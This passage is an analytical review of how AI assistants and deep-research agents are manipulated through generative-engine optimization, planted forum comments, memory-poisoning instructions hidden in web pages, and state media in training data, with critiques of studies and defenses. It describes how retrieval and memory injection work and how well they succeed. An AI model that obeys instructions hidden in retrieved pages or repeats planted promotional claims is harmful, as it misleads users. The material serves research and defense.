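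The 52% doesn't measure the articles' effect, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these brands without them. ChatGPT's citations of its advertisers lack the same baseline. Some of the brands have independent coverage, and a brand that spends heavily on GEO may also spend heavily on other marketing. The category leaders can't serve as a baseline because they are different, usually better-known brands. Even the gap between clients and leaders is uncertain, since with only 14 questions the data are compatible with anything from clients trailing by 37 percentage points to leading by 7.

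In the first test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it, and in 15% of other answers. The articles may explain the difference, but a popular brand is more likely to appear in both pages and answers regardless of its marketing. However, brands with more placements were not named more often, either among the 14 clients or in a separate test of 40 brands. This suggests that buying more articles doesn't reliably lead to more recommendations, although an effect could be hidden if the brands that assistants rarely name buy the most articles.

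The bicycle campaign offers more specific evidence. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming the brand. Many were rankings, including one that named the brand king in a "one king and four queens" hierarchy of bicycle makers. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and 51 of the 98 sources behind its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. A model is unlikely to produce such an odd phrase by chance, though the researchers couldn't tell which page it came from. Google's AI summaries, by contrast, named an older rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

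Assistants also reported facts that clients would rather hide. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalized it, even though the network's articles defended the company.

A GEO company could measure the effect of its articles by starting its clients' campaigns in random order and asking assistants the same questions throughout. If clients whose campaigns had begun appeared in the answers more often than those still waiting, the articles would be the likely reason. Controlled tests of planted comments are closer to this design than Tang and colleagues' study is.

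### Judging articles or judging accounts

Fact-checking is a poor defense against GEO because a page rewritten to attract AI assistants can be as accurate as the original. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents GEO Defender, a system trained to recognize the rewriting.

The first part of the system re-ranks the retrieved pages before the answering model reads them. Li and colleagues took honest pages, rewrote them with known GEO methods, and trained a ranking model to put both the original and another relevant page above the rewritten version. For each page *d*, the training compares the new ranking with the old one:

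*r*(*d*) = ln(*p*ₙₑw(*d*)/*p*ₒₗd(*d*)),

where *p* is the page's share of the ranking model's preference among all the candidates. If a rewritten page falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its *r* is −1.39. If the original rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its *r* is 0.41. The training widens the gap between these values, while a penalty keeps the values for the two honest pages close together, so that the model doesn't reshuffle them needlessly.

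The second part gives the answering model written guidelines for choosing sources. Another model compiles these guidelines from earlier successes and failures. Across seven GEO methods and five answering models, the full system cut the attacks' average success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the models still used 94.12% of the honest evidence.

GEO Defender may work less well against the Chinese network. It was trained on manipulated pages that each had an honest original, whereas the network's articles were written as advertisements from the start. The articles are also hard to identify by style. In Tang and colleagues' first test, 86% of the cited pages linked to the network under the broad definition were titled as rankings or buying guides, but so were 49% of the other cited pages. A filter that blocked such titles would therefore remove about half of the unrelated pages, and the network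 has already begun to use other formats.

The network's coordination is harder to hide than its style, although reading a single article wouldn't reveal it. In the median case on Bilibili, an account promoting a client shared 61.5% of its active weeks with another account promoting the same client, compared with 29.4% expected by chance. This comparison is partly circular because the researchers had used simultaneous posting to identify accounts, but the pattern remained when they excluded accounts identified by that sign alone. Nearly half of the placements that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title did so within an hour of the Bilibili version.

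Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source. If an assistant retrieved ten rankings of liver pills and six came from one such group, those six would count as one opinion. Content platforms are well placed to find these groups because they can see when accounts post and what they copy. Baidu has an additional advantage because it runs both a content platform, Baijiahao, and an assistant, Wenxin. But GEO companies could respond by spacing out their posts and varying their titles, which would raise their costs. A platform would also need to test for false alarms on more than seven ordinary accounts, or it might punish small publishers that merely reprint the same press releases.

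DeepSeek opened its search system to outside developers on October 17, 2026, and said that the system filters out GEO manipulation, according to *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026). DeepSeek had the lowest broad share in Tang and colleagues' test that month, but without an earlier measurement nobody can tell whether the filter was responsible.

### Recommendations in an assistant's memory

Companies can also try to influence future answers without getting a page into the search results each time. Microsoft reported in 2026 that companies were placing recommendations in assistants' memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user and consult in later conversations. China Media Project (2026) links the Apollo-9 case to this wider "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and describes manipulation through hidden instructions. By CCTV's account, however, the Apollo-9 articles needed no hidden instructions,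 because the assistants found them by searching and accepted their claims.

Suppose a supplement shop hides an instruction in a web page for assistants to remember the shop as a trusted source. A user asks an assistant to summarize the page, and the assistant saves the instruction as a note in its memory. Weeks later, the user asks about joint pain and the assistant recommends the shop, although it has retrieved nothing from the shop's website. Blocking the page then would not delete the note. An audit that used new accounts would miss the problem because the note affects only that user.

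Neither better ranking of search results nor a search for coordinated accounts can prevent this. Providers could instead require the user's approval before an assistant saves anything from a web page, and let users see and delete what it has saved.

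## Planted comments on pages that research agents read

The Chinese network needed thousands of accounts, but an outsider may need only one comment if assistants keep retrieving the page it appears on. Zhang and colleagues tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or business to the text the agents received from one web page. Between 22% and 37% of the reports named the product or business.

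### Why many searches return the same pages

A deep-research agent breaks a question into parts and searches for each. The study's three open-source agents do this differently. In STORM, a model generates questions about the topic from three perspectives. Co-STORM simulates a discussion between several agents, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and searches for each branch.

A research agent asked about the best Mexican food near Austin might search separately for tacos, Tex-Mex and restaurants that locals like. A long forum thread about Mexican food in Austin matches all three, so running more searches makes the agent more likely to find that thread. If each of nine searches had an independent 10% chance of returning it, the agent would find it at least once 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). Searches on one topic aren't independent, but STORM, which retrieved 28.4 pages per question, encountered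 altered pages more often than Co-STORM (12.5 pages) and OmniThink (5.9 pages).

The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to these agents and to two commercial ones, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research. They counted pages from eight UGC platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. These pages made up 17% of the addresses Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's. The researchers could see only what the commercial agents cited. UGC accounted for 12.1% of Gemini's 5,157 citations but only three of OpenAI's 748. OpenAI's agent may have read more UGC pages than it cited, but its result suggests that a provider can largely keep them out of its citations.

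The same pages also kept reappearing. Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieves it:

*ρ* = (questions for which the agent retrieves the page) / (all questions on the topic).

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, giving it a recurrence of 1. In at least ten of the 11 topics, each open agent retrieved the same page of user-generated content for more than one question.

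Some of this repetition comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked topics on which people value advice from other users, and GPT-5.1 produced most of the questions on each topic by rewording one to three originals. Any search engine should return similar pages for two ways of asking about brunch in Detroit. The overlap therefore shows that an outsider doesn't have to guess a user's exact words, but it doesn't show that agents rely on a handful of pages for everything. For weight-loss supplements, only one UGC page recurred in any of the open agents, probably because health authorities and other established sites dominate the search results.

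### A test that left the web unchanged

Posting false comments on real forums would have misled the people who read them, so the researchers altered only what the agents received. Their software intercepted each open agent's search results. If the results included the chosen page, it added a short promotional text to that page's excerpt; otherwise it changed nothing. Each text promoted something imaginary, such as a restaurant near Austin. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports.

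The researchers recorded three events:

- **Exposure (*E*):** a search returns the chosen page and the agent receives the altered text.
- **Citation (*C*):** the report cites the altered page.
- **Mention (*M*):** the report names the imaginary product or business.

A report can cite the altered thread without mentioning the imaginary restaurant planted in it. For example, it might cite the thread only for its praise of a real restaurant.

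The probability of a mention is

Pr[*M*] = Pr[*E*] × Pr[*M* given *E*] + Pr[not *E*] × Pr[*M* given not *E*].

An agent that hasn't received the planted text has no reason to name a restaurant that doesn't exist, and the researchers found no report that did. The second product is therefore zero, which leaves

Pr[*M*] = Pr[*E*] × Pr[*M* given *E*].

Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6% of runs (the exposure rate) and named the imaginary item in 50.6% of those runs (the conditional effect). Multiplying the two gives an overall rate of 30.7%.

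The shorter formula would overstate the effect of a comment about a real business, because agents might name the business anyway. If agents would have named a real restaurant in 40% of the same reports without the comment, the comment would have raised the overall rate by only 0.606 × (0.506 − 0.40), or about 6 percentage points.

### One page, several pages and full threads

In each table entry, the overall mention rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the conditional mention rate. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

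| What the researchers altered | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt from one page | 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7% | 76.2% × 48.6% = 37.1% | 57.4% × 37.8% = 21.7% |
| Excerpts from three pages | 66.1% × 61.9% = 40.9% | 87.5% × 52.4% = 45.8% | 78.7% × 41.7% = 32.8% |
| Excerpts from any page in one forum | 66.7% × 61.0% = 40.7% | 90.3% × 56.9% = 51.4% | 86.4% × 23.1% = 20.0% |
| Three full threads | 35.7% × 52.5% = 18.8% | 75.6% × 40.6% = 30.7% | 61.7% × 29.7% = 18.3% |

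The study's abstract is misleading about these percentages. It says that reports "cited" the text from one altered page in 38–51% of cases, but that range is the conditional mention rate, as the introduction explains. Overall, 22–37% of reports mentioned the imaginary item and 34–61% cited the altered page. The abstract also gives "30-53% citation rates" for poisoning an entire Reddit forum. These are also conditional mention rates, from the test with three full threads, where only 18–31% of all reports contained a mention.

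In the first three tests, the agents received search excerpts of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks the simple page requests they make. For the last test, the researchers supplied archived threads of about 1,000 words and added roughly 130 words to each. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Compared with the results for three altered excerpts, the conditional mention rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the planted texts were ten times longer. This comparison is fairer than the one Zhang and colleagues make with a single altered excerpt, where they find only a modest decline.

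An agent's design also affects how likely planted text is to reach its report. Co-STORM adds every retrieved excerpt to its notes without checking it, and it cited the altered page in every run with an exposure. OmniThink passes on only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, and it named the imaginary item least often. The subject mattered too. After exposure, the agents named an imaginary cryptocurrency in at most 30% of reports but an imaginary roadside-assistance company in at least 45%. The researchers suspect that the model is more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

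The exposure rates are probably higher than a real outsider would achieve, because the researchers chose each page from records of what the agents had retrieved for the same questions. An outsider would have to infer this from ordinary searches. The researchers also seem to have left some questions out of the calculation, since 76.2% cannot be a share of 176 single runs (134 would be 76.1% and 135 would be 76.7%). If they dropped topics that offered no suitable page, the rest would look more vulnerable than the full set. Other choices in the test put the planted text at a disadvantage, so the overall bias is uncertain.

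### A compound that does not exist

After the moderators of r/biohackers banned posts about peptides and hormones, the researchers ran a further test on supplements. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts, mostly about compounds with little authoritative evidence behind them, and gave them to Co-STORM. The planted text, which promoted a compound that does not exist, reached Co-STORM in 99 runs (21.5%). Co-STORM's report named the compound in 46 of those runs (46.5%), or 10% of all runs.

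Zhang and colleagues describe this as recommending a fake compound 10% of the time, but they checked only whether the compound's name appeared. In the example they print, the report says some users had switched to it. That is milder than a recommendation, though a reader already dissatisfied with a supplement might well act on it.

In the main test, Co-STORM had no exposures on questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight. Forum pages reached the agent more often in the second test, possibly because obscure compounds are closer to a data void. The rate conditional on exposure was close to the 50.6% for other subjects, so users asking health questions had little extra protection once the agent had received the text.

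### Who can publish on the pages that assistants cite

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes deep-research agents as the tools that ChatGPT and Google's AI search use to fetch web content. But the researchers measured only citations for those two products. They did not attack either one, because they could not alter what a commercial agent retrieves without posting on the live web.

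In an earlier study, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) also used citations to estimate how exposed commercial assistants are. They classified sources by their "content-injection barrier", or how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. Anyone who registers can publish on a low-barrier source, such as Reddit, X or a personal blog. Medium-barrier sources, such as newspapers and companies, have editors. High-barrier sources are universities and governments. They counted political parties' own websites separately.

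On September 4, 2025, researchers asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini with web search 280 questions about the policies of nine Japanese and five US parties. They put each question to each model five times, which produced 4,200 answers. A party's own website supplied 61–63% of the citations in answers about Japan, but 27–44% in answers about the United States. At least by this measure, an outsider has more opportunities to misrepresent a US party than a Japanese one.

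The paper's summary says that about 30% of citations went to low-barrier sources, but that is true only of Gemini's answers about the United States (30.9%). For Japan, the share was 19.9% for Gemini and 7.2% for GPT-5. GPT-5's share for the United States cannot have exceeded about 8%, because other kinds of source account for the rest. The share was higher for some small parties, at around 40% in Gemini's and Claude's answers about the Libertarian and Constitution parties.

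The true shares of low-barrier sources, the easiest places to publish, may be somewhat higher. Two AI models sorted the publishers, and the researchers settled disagreements. The models' instructions list Reddit as an example of mass media, which would make it a medium-barrier source, but the paper calls Reddit low-barrier. If the models followed the instructions and nobody corrected the result, the study undercounts low-barrier sources.

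Mochizuki and colleagues also found that answers tended to resemble low-barrier sources less closely than other sources. They compared every sentence of an answer with every sentence of a cited page and kept the highest similarity score. The lower scores are weak evidence that forum posts have less influence, because an assistant can adopt a claim from a chatty post but reword it, while it may repeat a party's formal policy statement almost unchanged. A long page also has more sentences that might match by chance.

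Gemini's 30.9% is compatible with the 12.1% that Zhang and colleagues found for Gemini Deep Research, because the first figure includes personal websites as well as forums, and the two studies tested different products on different subjects. Neither figure is an exposure rate. A low barrier makes it easy to publish a page, but the assistant's search still has to find it.

### The hot-dog champion

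As a test, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website in February 2026 that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with Germain in first place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that the championship described in the article did not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries were repeating Germain's claim, though Claude did not.

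Like the invented wristband on Chinese television, this was an easy test, because nobody else had written about the subject. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article claiming the title, but the AI still named Germain. He attributes this to the BBC's report and several blog posts, which had by then repeated the original claim, even though the BBC said it was false. This was only one attempt, but it is consistent with the idea that a single page has less influence once others cover the subject.

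Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports a similar result from a larger live test. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited the concept within a week. This did not work for most of the other topics the researchers tried.

Germain also found more serious examples already online. According to Gizmodo, a brand of cannabis gummies had got AI to say falsely that its products had no side effects. Answers about hair-transplant clinics and gold investments drew on press releases from companies that ranked highly in those answers.

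### What providers changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog question, Google's summary said no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT called the story misinformation when pressed. The companies may have fixed this particular answer, or the assistants may have found the new articles explaining the hoax.

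On May 15, 2026, Google revised its spam policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google says that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that the definition of spam had not previously mentioned AI. But Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced, Ticong (2026) reports in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* also finds no new rules in the revision.

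Such penalties suit a self-published page, because whoever wrote the false claim also owns the site that loses visitors. They work less well against a comment on a popular forum. Google's policy covers spam in forum threads, but demoting the whole thread would mostly hurt the forum and its honest contributors. The forum is better placed to remove just the comment. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that new AI tools reduced Reddit users' exposure to spam by 20% and removed nearly two million fake votes a day. Those figures don't measure how much planted text still reaches assistants.

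### Blocking sources and filtering text

An agent's developer could block user-generated content altogether. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, removing the eight platforms from its search results. The agent did not search for replacements, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and their average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

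The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence for that. They argue that the scores mainly reflect how well the model writes and can miss the loss of first-hand accounts. This is plausible, since someone cancelling an internet contract may learn more from frustrated customers than from the company's help page. But to show this harm, they would need to check whether users of the blocked version get worse practical advice. Blocking these platforms also wouldn't have stopped Germain, whose article was on a personal website.

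Filters that look for strange text did worse. Many rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. Some earlier attacks used garbled text, which scores high, but the text in this study was fluent advertising and scored lower than ordinary Reddit posts. A filter that removed high-perplexity passages would therefore tend to delete real people's comments and keep the planted ones. Reversing the filter would not help much. Given one altered and one ordinary excerpt, the three methods would then have picked out the altered one only 62–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

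Comparing finished reports was no more useful. Reports containing the imaginary item were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. This is unsurprising because the clean reports answered different questions, and two clean reports on the same question would have made a better baseline. An agent in actual use would also have no guaranteed clean version to compare with.

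The researchers did not test how well a language model could screen each excerpt for manipulation, but they estimated that checking only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of times the agents call a model, and checking every page would add 33–61%. An agent could also search for each product or business by name before recommending it. That might have exposed the imaginary restaurant, which has no address and no customers, but it would do little against a real supplement whose seller has a website and has paid for favorable articles.

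## State media in training data

A government that controls the press can affect AI assistants' answers without planting content for them. State outlets publish large amounts of free text, and AI developers collect it along with the rest of the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) presents six studies of this influence, five of them on China. It concludes that commercial models already give more favorable answers about governments that control the press because of what the models learned in training. No single study proves this, and the researchers changed a model's training data in only one of them.

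| Study | Sample | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for state text in a public training set | 189 million Chinese documents | 1.64% matched | Descriptive |
| Phrase-completion test of commercial models | 1,000 phrases typical of state media | Models completed 3% to almost 10% | Descriptive |
| Further training of Llama 2 on scripted news | 144 questions | Answers more favorable to China's government almost 80% of the time | Causal, for that model |
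| Same questions in Chinese and English | 70 questions about China, 191 about other subjects | Human judges found the Chinese answer about China more favorable 75.3% of the time | Causal for language, not for state media |
| The same comparison with real people's questions | 952 questions | Chinese answers again more favorable | As above |
| Comparison of 37 countries | 4,941 questions | Local-language answers more favorable where the press is less free | Correlational |

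### State text in a public training set

The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a training set derived from Common Crawl, for wording that matched two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

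Two documents counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. If each document contains *n* different sequences and they share *k* of them, the similarity is *k*/*n*. A 200-word article has 196 such sequences, so two articles of that length would match if they shared 40, for instance in one identical 44-word passage.

About 3.1 million documents matched. The rate was much higher for documents about politics, reaching 24% for one keyword, while documents about soccer and the weather stayed near the average. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state text is 41 times more common in such data than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure counts state wording on any website but Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied text from both, the ratio was still 12.

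### What commercial models had memorized

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their full training data, so the researchers tested whether GPT and Claude models could complete phrases from state media. They chose 20-word phrases that best distinguished state media from other Chinese web text and gave the models the first ten words of each. They counted a completion as memorized if it was close to the original, with a normalized edit distance below 0.4.

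A model might guess the end of a stock phrase without having seen it, so the researchers ran the same test on common phrases from other web pages. The models completed the state phrases at least as often. This is good evidence that they saw the wording in training, but not that they saw it on a state outlet's website or that it affected their answers. Newer models complete the phrases much more often, perhaps only because larger models memorize more of everything.

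### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original training included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 more documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news with similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same English training in answering questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a version that had not been trained on the Chinese documents.

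After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time (50% would mean no change). The other two sets of documents also raised the rate, though less, so part of the shift came from Chinese text in general. When asked in Chinese, the original model described China as autocratic. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as democratic, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still described it as autocratic.

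This is the strongest of the six studies because the researchers controlled what the model learned. It may still exaggerate the effect on commercial models, because the researchers trained Llama on the state news last and, as they warn in Good Authority, recently added documents tend to influence a model more. A closer imitation of commercial training would mix the articles into the data from the start, as another experiment did with false medical documents.

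### Asking in Chinese and in English

The extra training had its largest effect on answers in Chinese. If commercial models had also learned from state media, their Chinese answers should favor China's government more than their English ones. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and had nine people pick the more favorable answer in each pair, using translations to hide the original language. On questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the Chinese answers were not simply more positive about everything.

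With an AI judge, the rate on questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These comparisons show that the language of a question affects the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may think well of China for reasons other than state control. The developer can also matter more than the language. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave a more favorable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, whether the researchers asked in Chinese or English.

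### The comparison of 37 countries

For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so that one government's media could dominate the text in that language. They asked four GPT and Claude models, in both the official language and English, about each country's leaders and institutions. In countries with the least press freedom, the official-language answer was usually more favorable than the English one. In countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or the English one was more favorable.

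The paper's models were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the work with newer ones. Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Across the newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favorable local-language answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

In flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington*, one critic objects that the paper's criteria for Chinese propaganda apply equally to official American history in English-language sources. This is a good reason not to treat the English answers as neutral, but it doesn't explain the pattern across countries, which also appeared when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison.

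A more serious difficulty is that countries with little press freedom differ from countries with a freer press in many other ways. Some of their languages have little text online, and their governments' critics may have fled and now write in English.

### Other reasons why answers change with the language

Models' answers also vary between languages when state propaganda is an unlikely cause. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the ranking reversed when the questionnaire was in Spanish or French rather than English. The broad pattern persisted with independent translations.

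*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) had eleven models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. It measured where each neutral text fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, but 88% of all variation came from differences between prompts in the same language on the same topic. Language accounted for about 7% of the total and the model for about 1%. Every model received the same translated prompts, so some of the 7% may be an effect of the translation.

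Large differences between languages aren't inevitable, though. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages on 97.9% of Swiss ballot questions, while Mistral did so on half.

The war in Ukraine is a more direct test, because the governments involved have tried hard to spread their own accounts. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how strongly three current models agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models agreed more with the pro-Ukrainian statements in every language, with scores of −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, which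 is spoken in the Central African Republic.

Mandarin and Sango both had more pro-Russian scores than Russian, which would be unexpected if Russian state media were the main cause. The Sango result may not reflect sympathy for Russia. A model that handles Sango badly might give middling ratings to every statement, which would also bring the score closer to zero.

Chupilkin also found that scores were more pro-Russian in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favorably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and in those of countries that give Ukraine less aid (a correlation of −0.71 with aid across 41 donors). State media could produce this pattern by shaping both public opinion and training data, but it could equally arise from models learning from what ordinary people in those countries write.

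### Whether state media is contamination

Most state media doesn't count as contamination, because it was written to influence people rather than AI assistants. Waight and colleagues call state media's influence on models so far "indirect and unintentional", and in Good Authority they write that they have no evidence of past attempts to influence models deliberately. The purpose of the Pravda network, by contrast, is disputed. Articles that a ministry published for models to learn from would be contamination, even if they read exactly like its earlier ones.

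Censorship fits the definition even less well. It removes criticism before a crawler can find it, so the training data may be one-sided even if it contains no propaganda to detect.

The answers can still be distorted. When an assistant denies that a government is autocratic, the government benefits and the user is worse informed. But the studies measured how favorable the answers were, not how accurate, so a favorable answer may be correct and the English one may be too harsh. Not all official influence is harmful, either. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, researchers found signs that public health agencies also influence models' answers, which a parent asking about vaccines would presumably want.

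### What remains when publishers block crawlers

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., October 2026) released a dataset of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training sets that also come from Common Crawl. About half are repeats from successive crawls, leaving 58 million distinct articles. The paper uses State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets' independence, to separate editorially controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, from independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC.

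Among state-media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets therefore grew from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, a much smaller increase than the rise in their share of state media suggests.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
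|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| Both | 0.36% | 0.19% |

Controlled outlets' share of the pages grew by about a quarter, while independent broadcasters almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute much of that disappearance to publishers opting out of crawling. From 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The controlled share had also jumped in 2016, because the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The researchers inferred these causes from the page counts, so other changes in what Common Crawl collects may have contributed.

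Publishers have good reason to block crawlers, since AI companies may use their work without paying. State outlets that want to spread a message have less reason to block them, and Waight and colleagues note that these outlets often have no paywall. Each independent publisher that blocks crawlers therefore leaves state-controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining news. Nobody has calculated that share, because Li and colleagues did not count private newspapers.

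Outlet ratings also affect the figures. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so reclassification changes the size of the share but doesn't explain its rise.

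Controlled outlets publish ordinary news as well as propaganda. The paper's examples include a Qatari report on a draw for soccer's FA Cup and a South African announcement of an album by the singer Davido.

### Small languages

State media makes up a much larger share of the data in some small languages. The table gives state media's share of all pages in FineWeb-2 and how much of that share came from controlled outlets.

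| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of state media from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share of state media isn't necessarily a problem. Public broadcasters supply much of the good text in Nynorsk and Māori, and a model would probably be worse without it. In Uyghur, by contrast, outlets rated as controlled account for at least a tenth of all pages, and the rest of the state media is unrated.

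The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, but the two studies counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, and Waight and colleagues searched for state wording on any site. Only 12% of the matches in the second study were on known government or news sites, which comes to about 0.2% of the Chinese documents. Counting only pages on state outlets' websites can therefore miss most of the state text that a model learns from, so the shares for small languages may also be too low.

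These figures also complicate the comparison of 37 countries. FineWeb-2 contains 238,000 pages in Turkmen and 59.5 million in Swedish, so a model's Turkmen answers may differ from its English ones partly because it was trained on so little Turkmen text.

### Searching one government's news

State media can also reach an answer through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked each question in the languages of the countries that claim the territory and supplied articles from their dataset. In one version, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media. In another, it retrieved articles from all the claimants.

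To measure bias, they compared how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia in different languages:

Δ = (*C* − *N*)/*N*,

where *C* is the rate of agreement in the language of the country that controls the territory, and *N* is the average rate in the other claimants' languages. If *C* is 80% and *N* is 40%, Δ is 100%.

Answers differed most when the models retrieved one country's English-language articles, which mainly address foreigners. In that case, Δ exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R, another open model. Retrieving from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but the English answers agreed least with Wikipedia.

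The researchers changed only the retrieved text, so they can attribute the differences to it. Their finding that state media makes answers less factual is weaker because Wikipedia was both the answer key and the alternative source, which gave it an advantage. A real assistant would also normally find newspapers and encyclopedias alongside state media, except in data voids, which may be common. The researchers' sample of English articles from controlled outlets included 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine, and more than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contained facts only from the Russian side.

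### Filtering out propaganda

Developers can remove state media before training, but they have to decide what counts as propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first removed websites on blocklists, drawing on the work of regulators such as Latvia's media council, which restricts access to sites that spread propaganda.

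The remaining Russian text still contained what they considered anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. To remove it, they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents.

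This method selects documents by subject, not by opinion. An exiled Russian journalist's report on the bombing of Kharkiv uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster's, so the filter would probably delete both. It could also delete a Russian history of the Gulag or health advice for gay men. Blocklists are more precise, but they depend on someone else's judgement. Excluding every outlet that State Media Monitor now rates as controlled would remove Voice of America and Al Jazeera. In Belarusian, it would also remove nearly 5% of an already small supply of text.

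Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated the model on grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge. None of those benchmarks measures whether the filter made the model's political answers more accurate. The filter could have made them less accurate by removing Russian texts that rebut propaganda. Such texts may have helped the Russian-oriented model in Kamińska and Klynina's test. Tilde could find out by training two small models, one with the deleted documents and one without, and asking both in Russian about the war.

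## False documents in training data: the medical experiment

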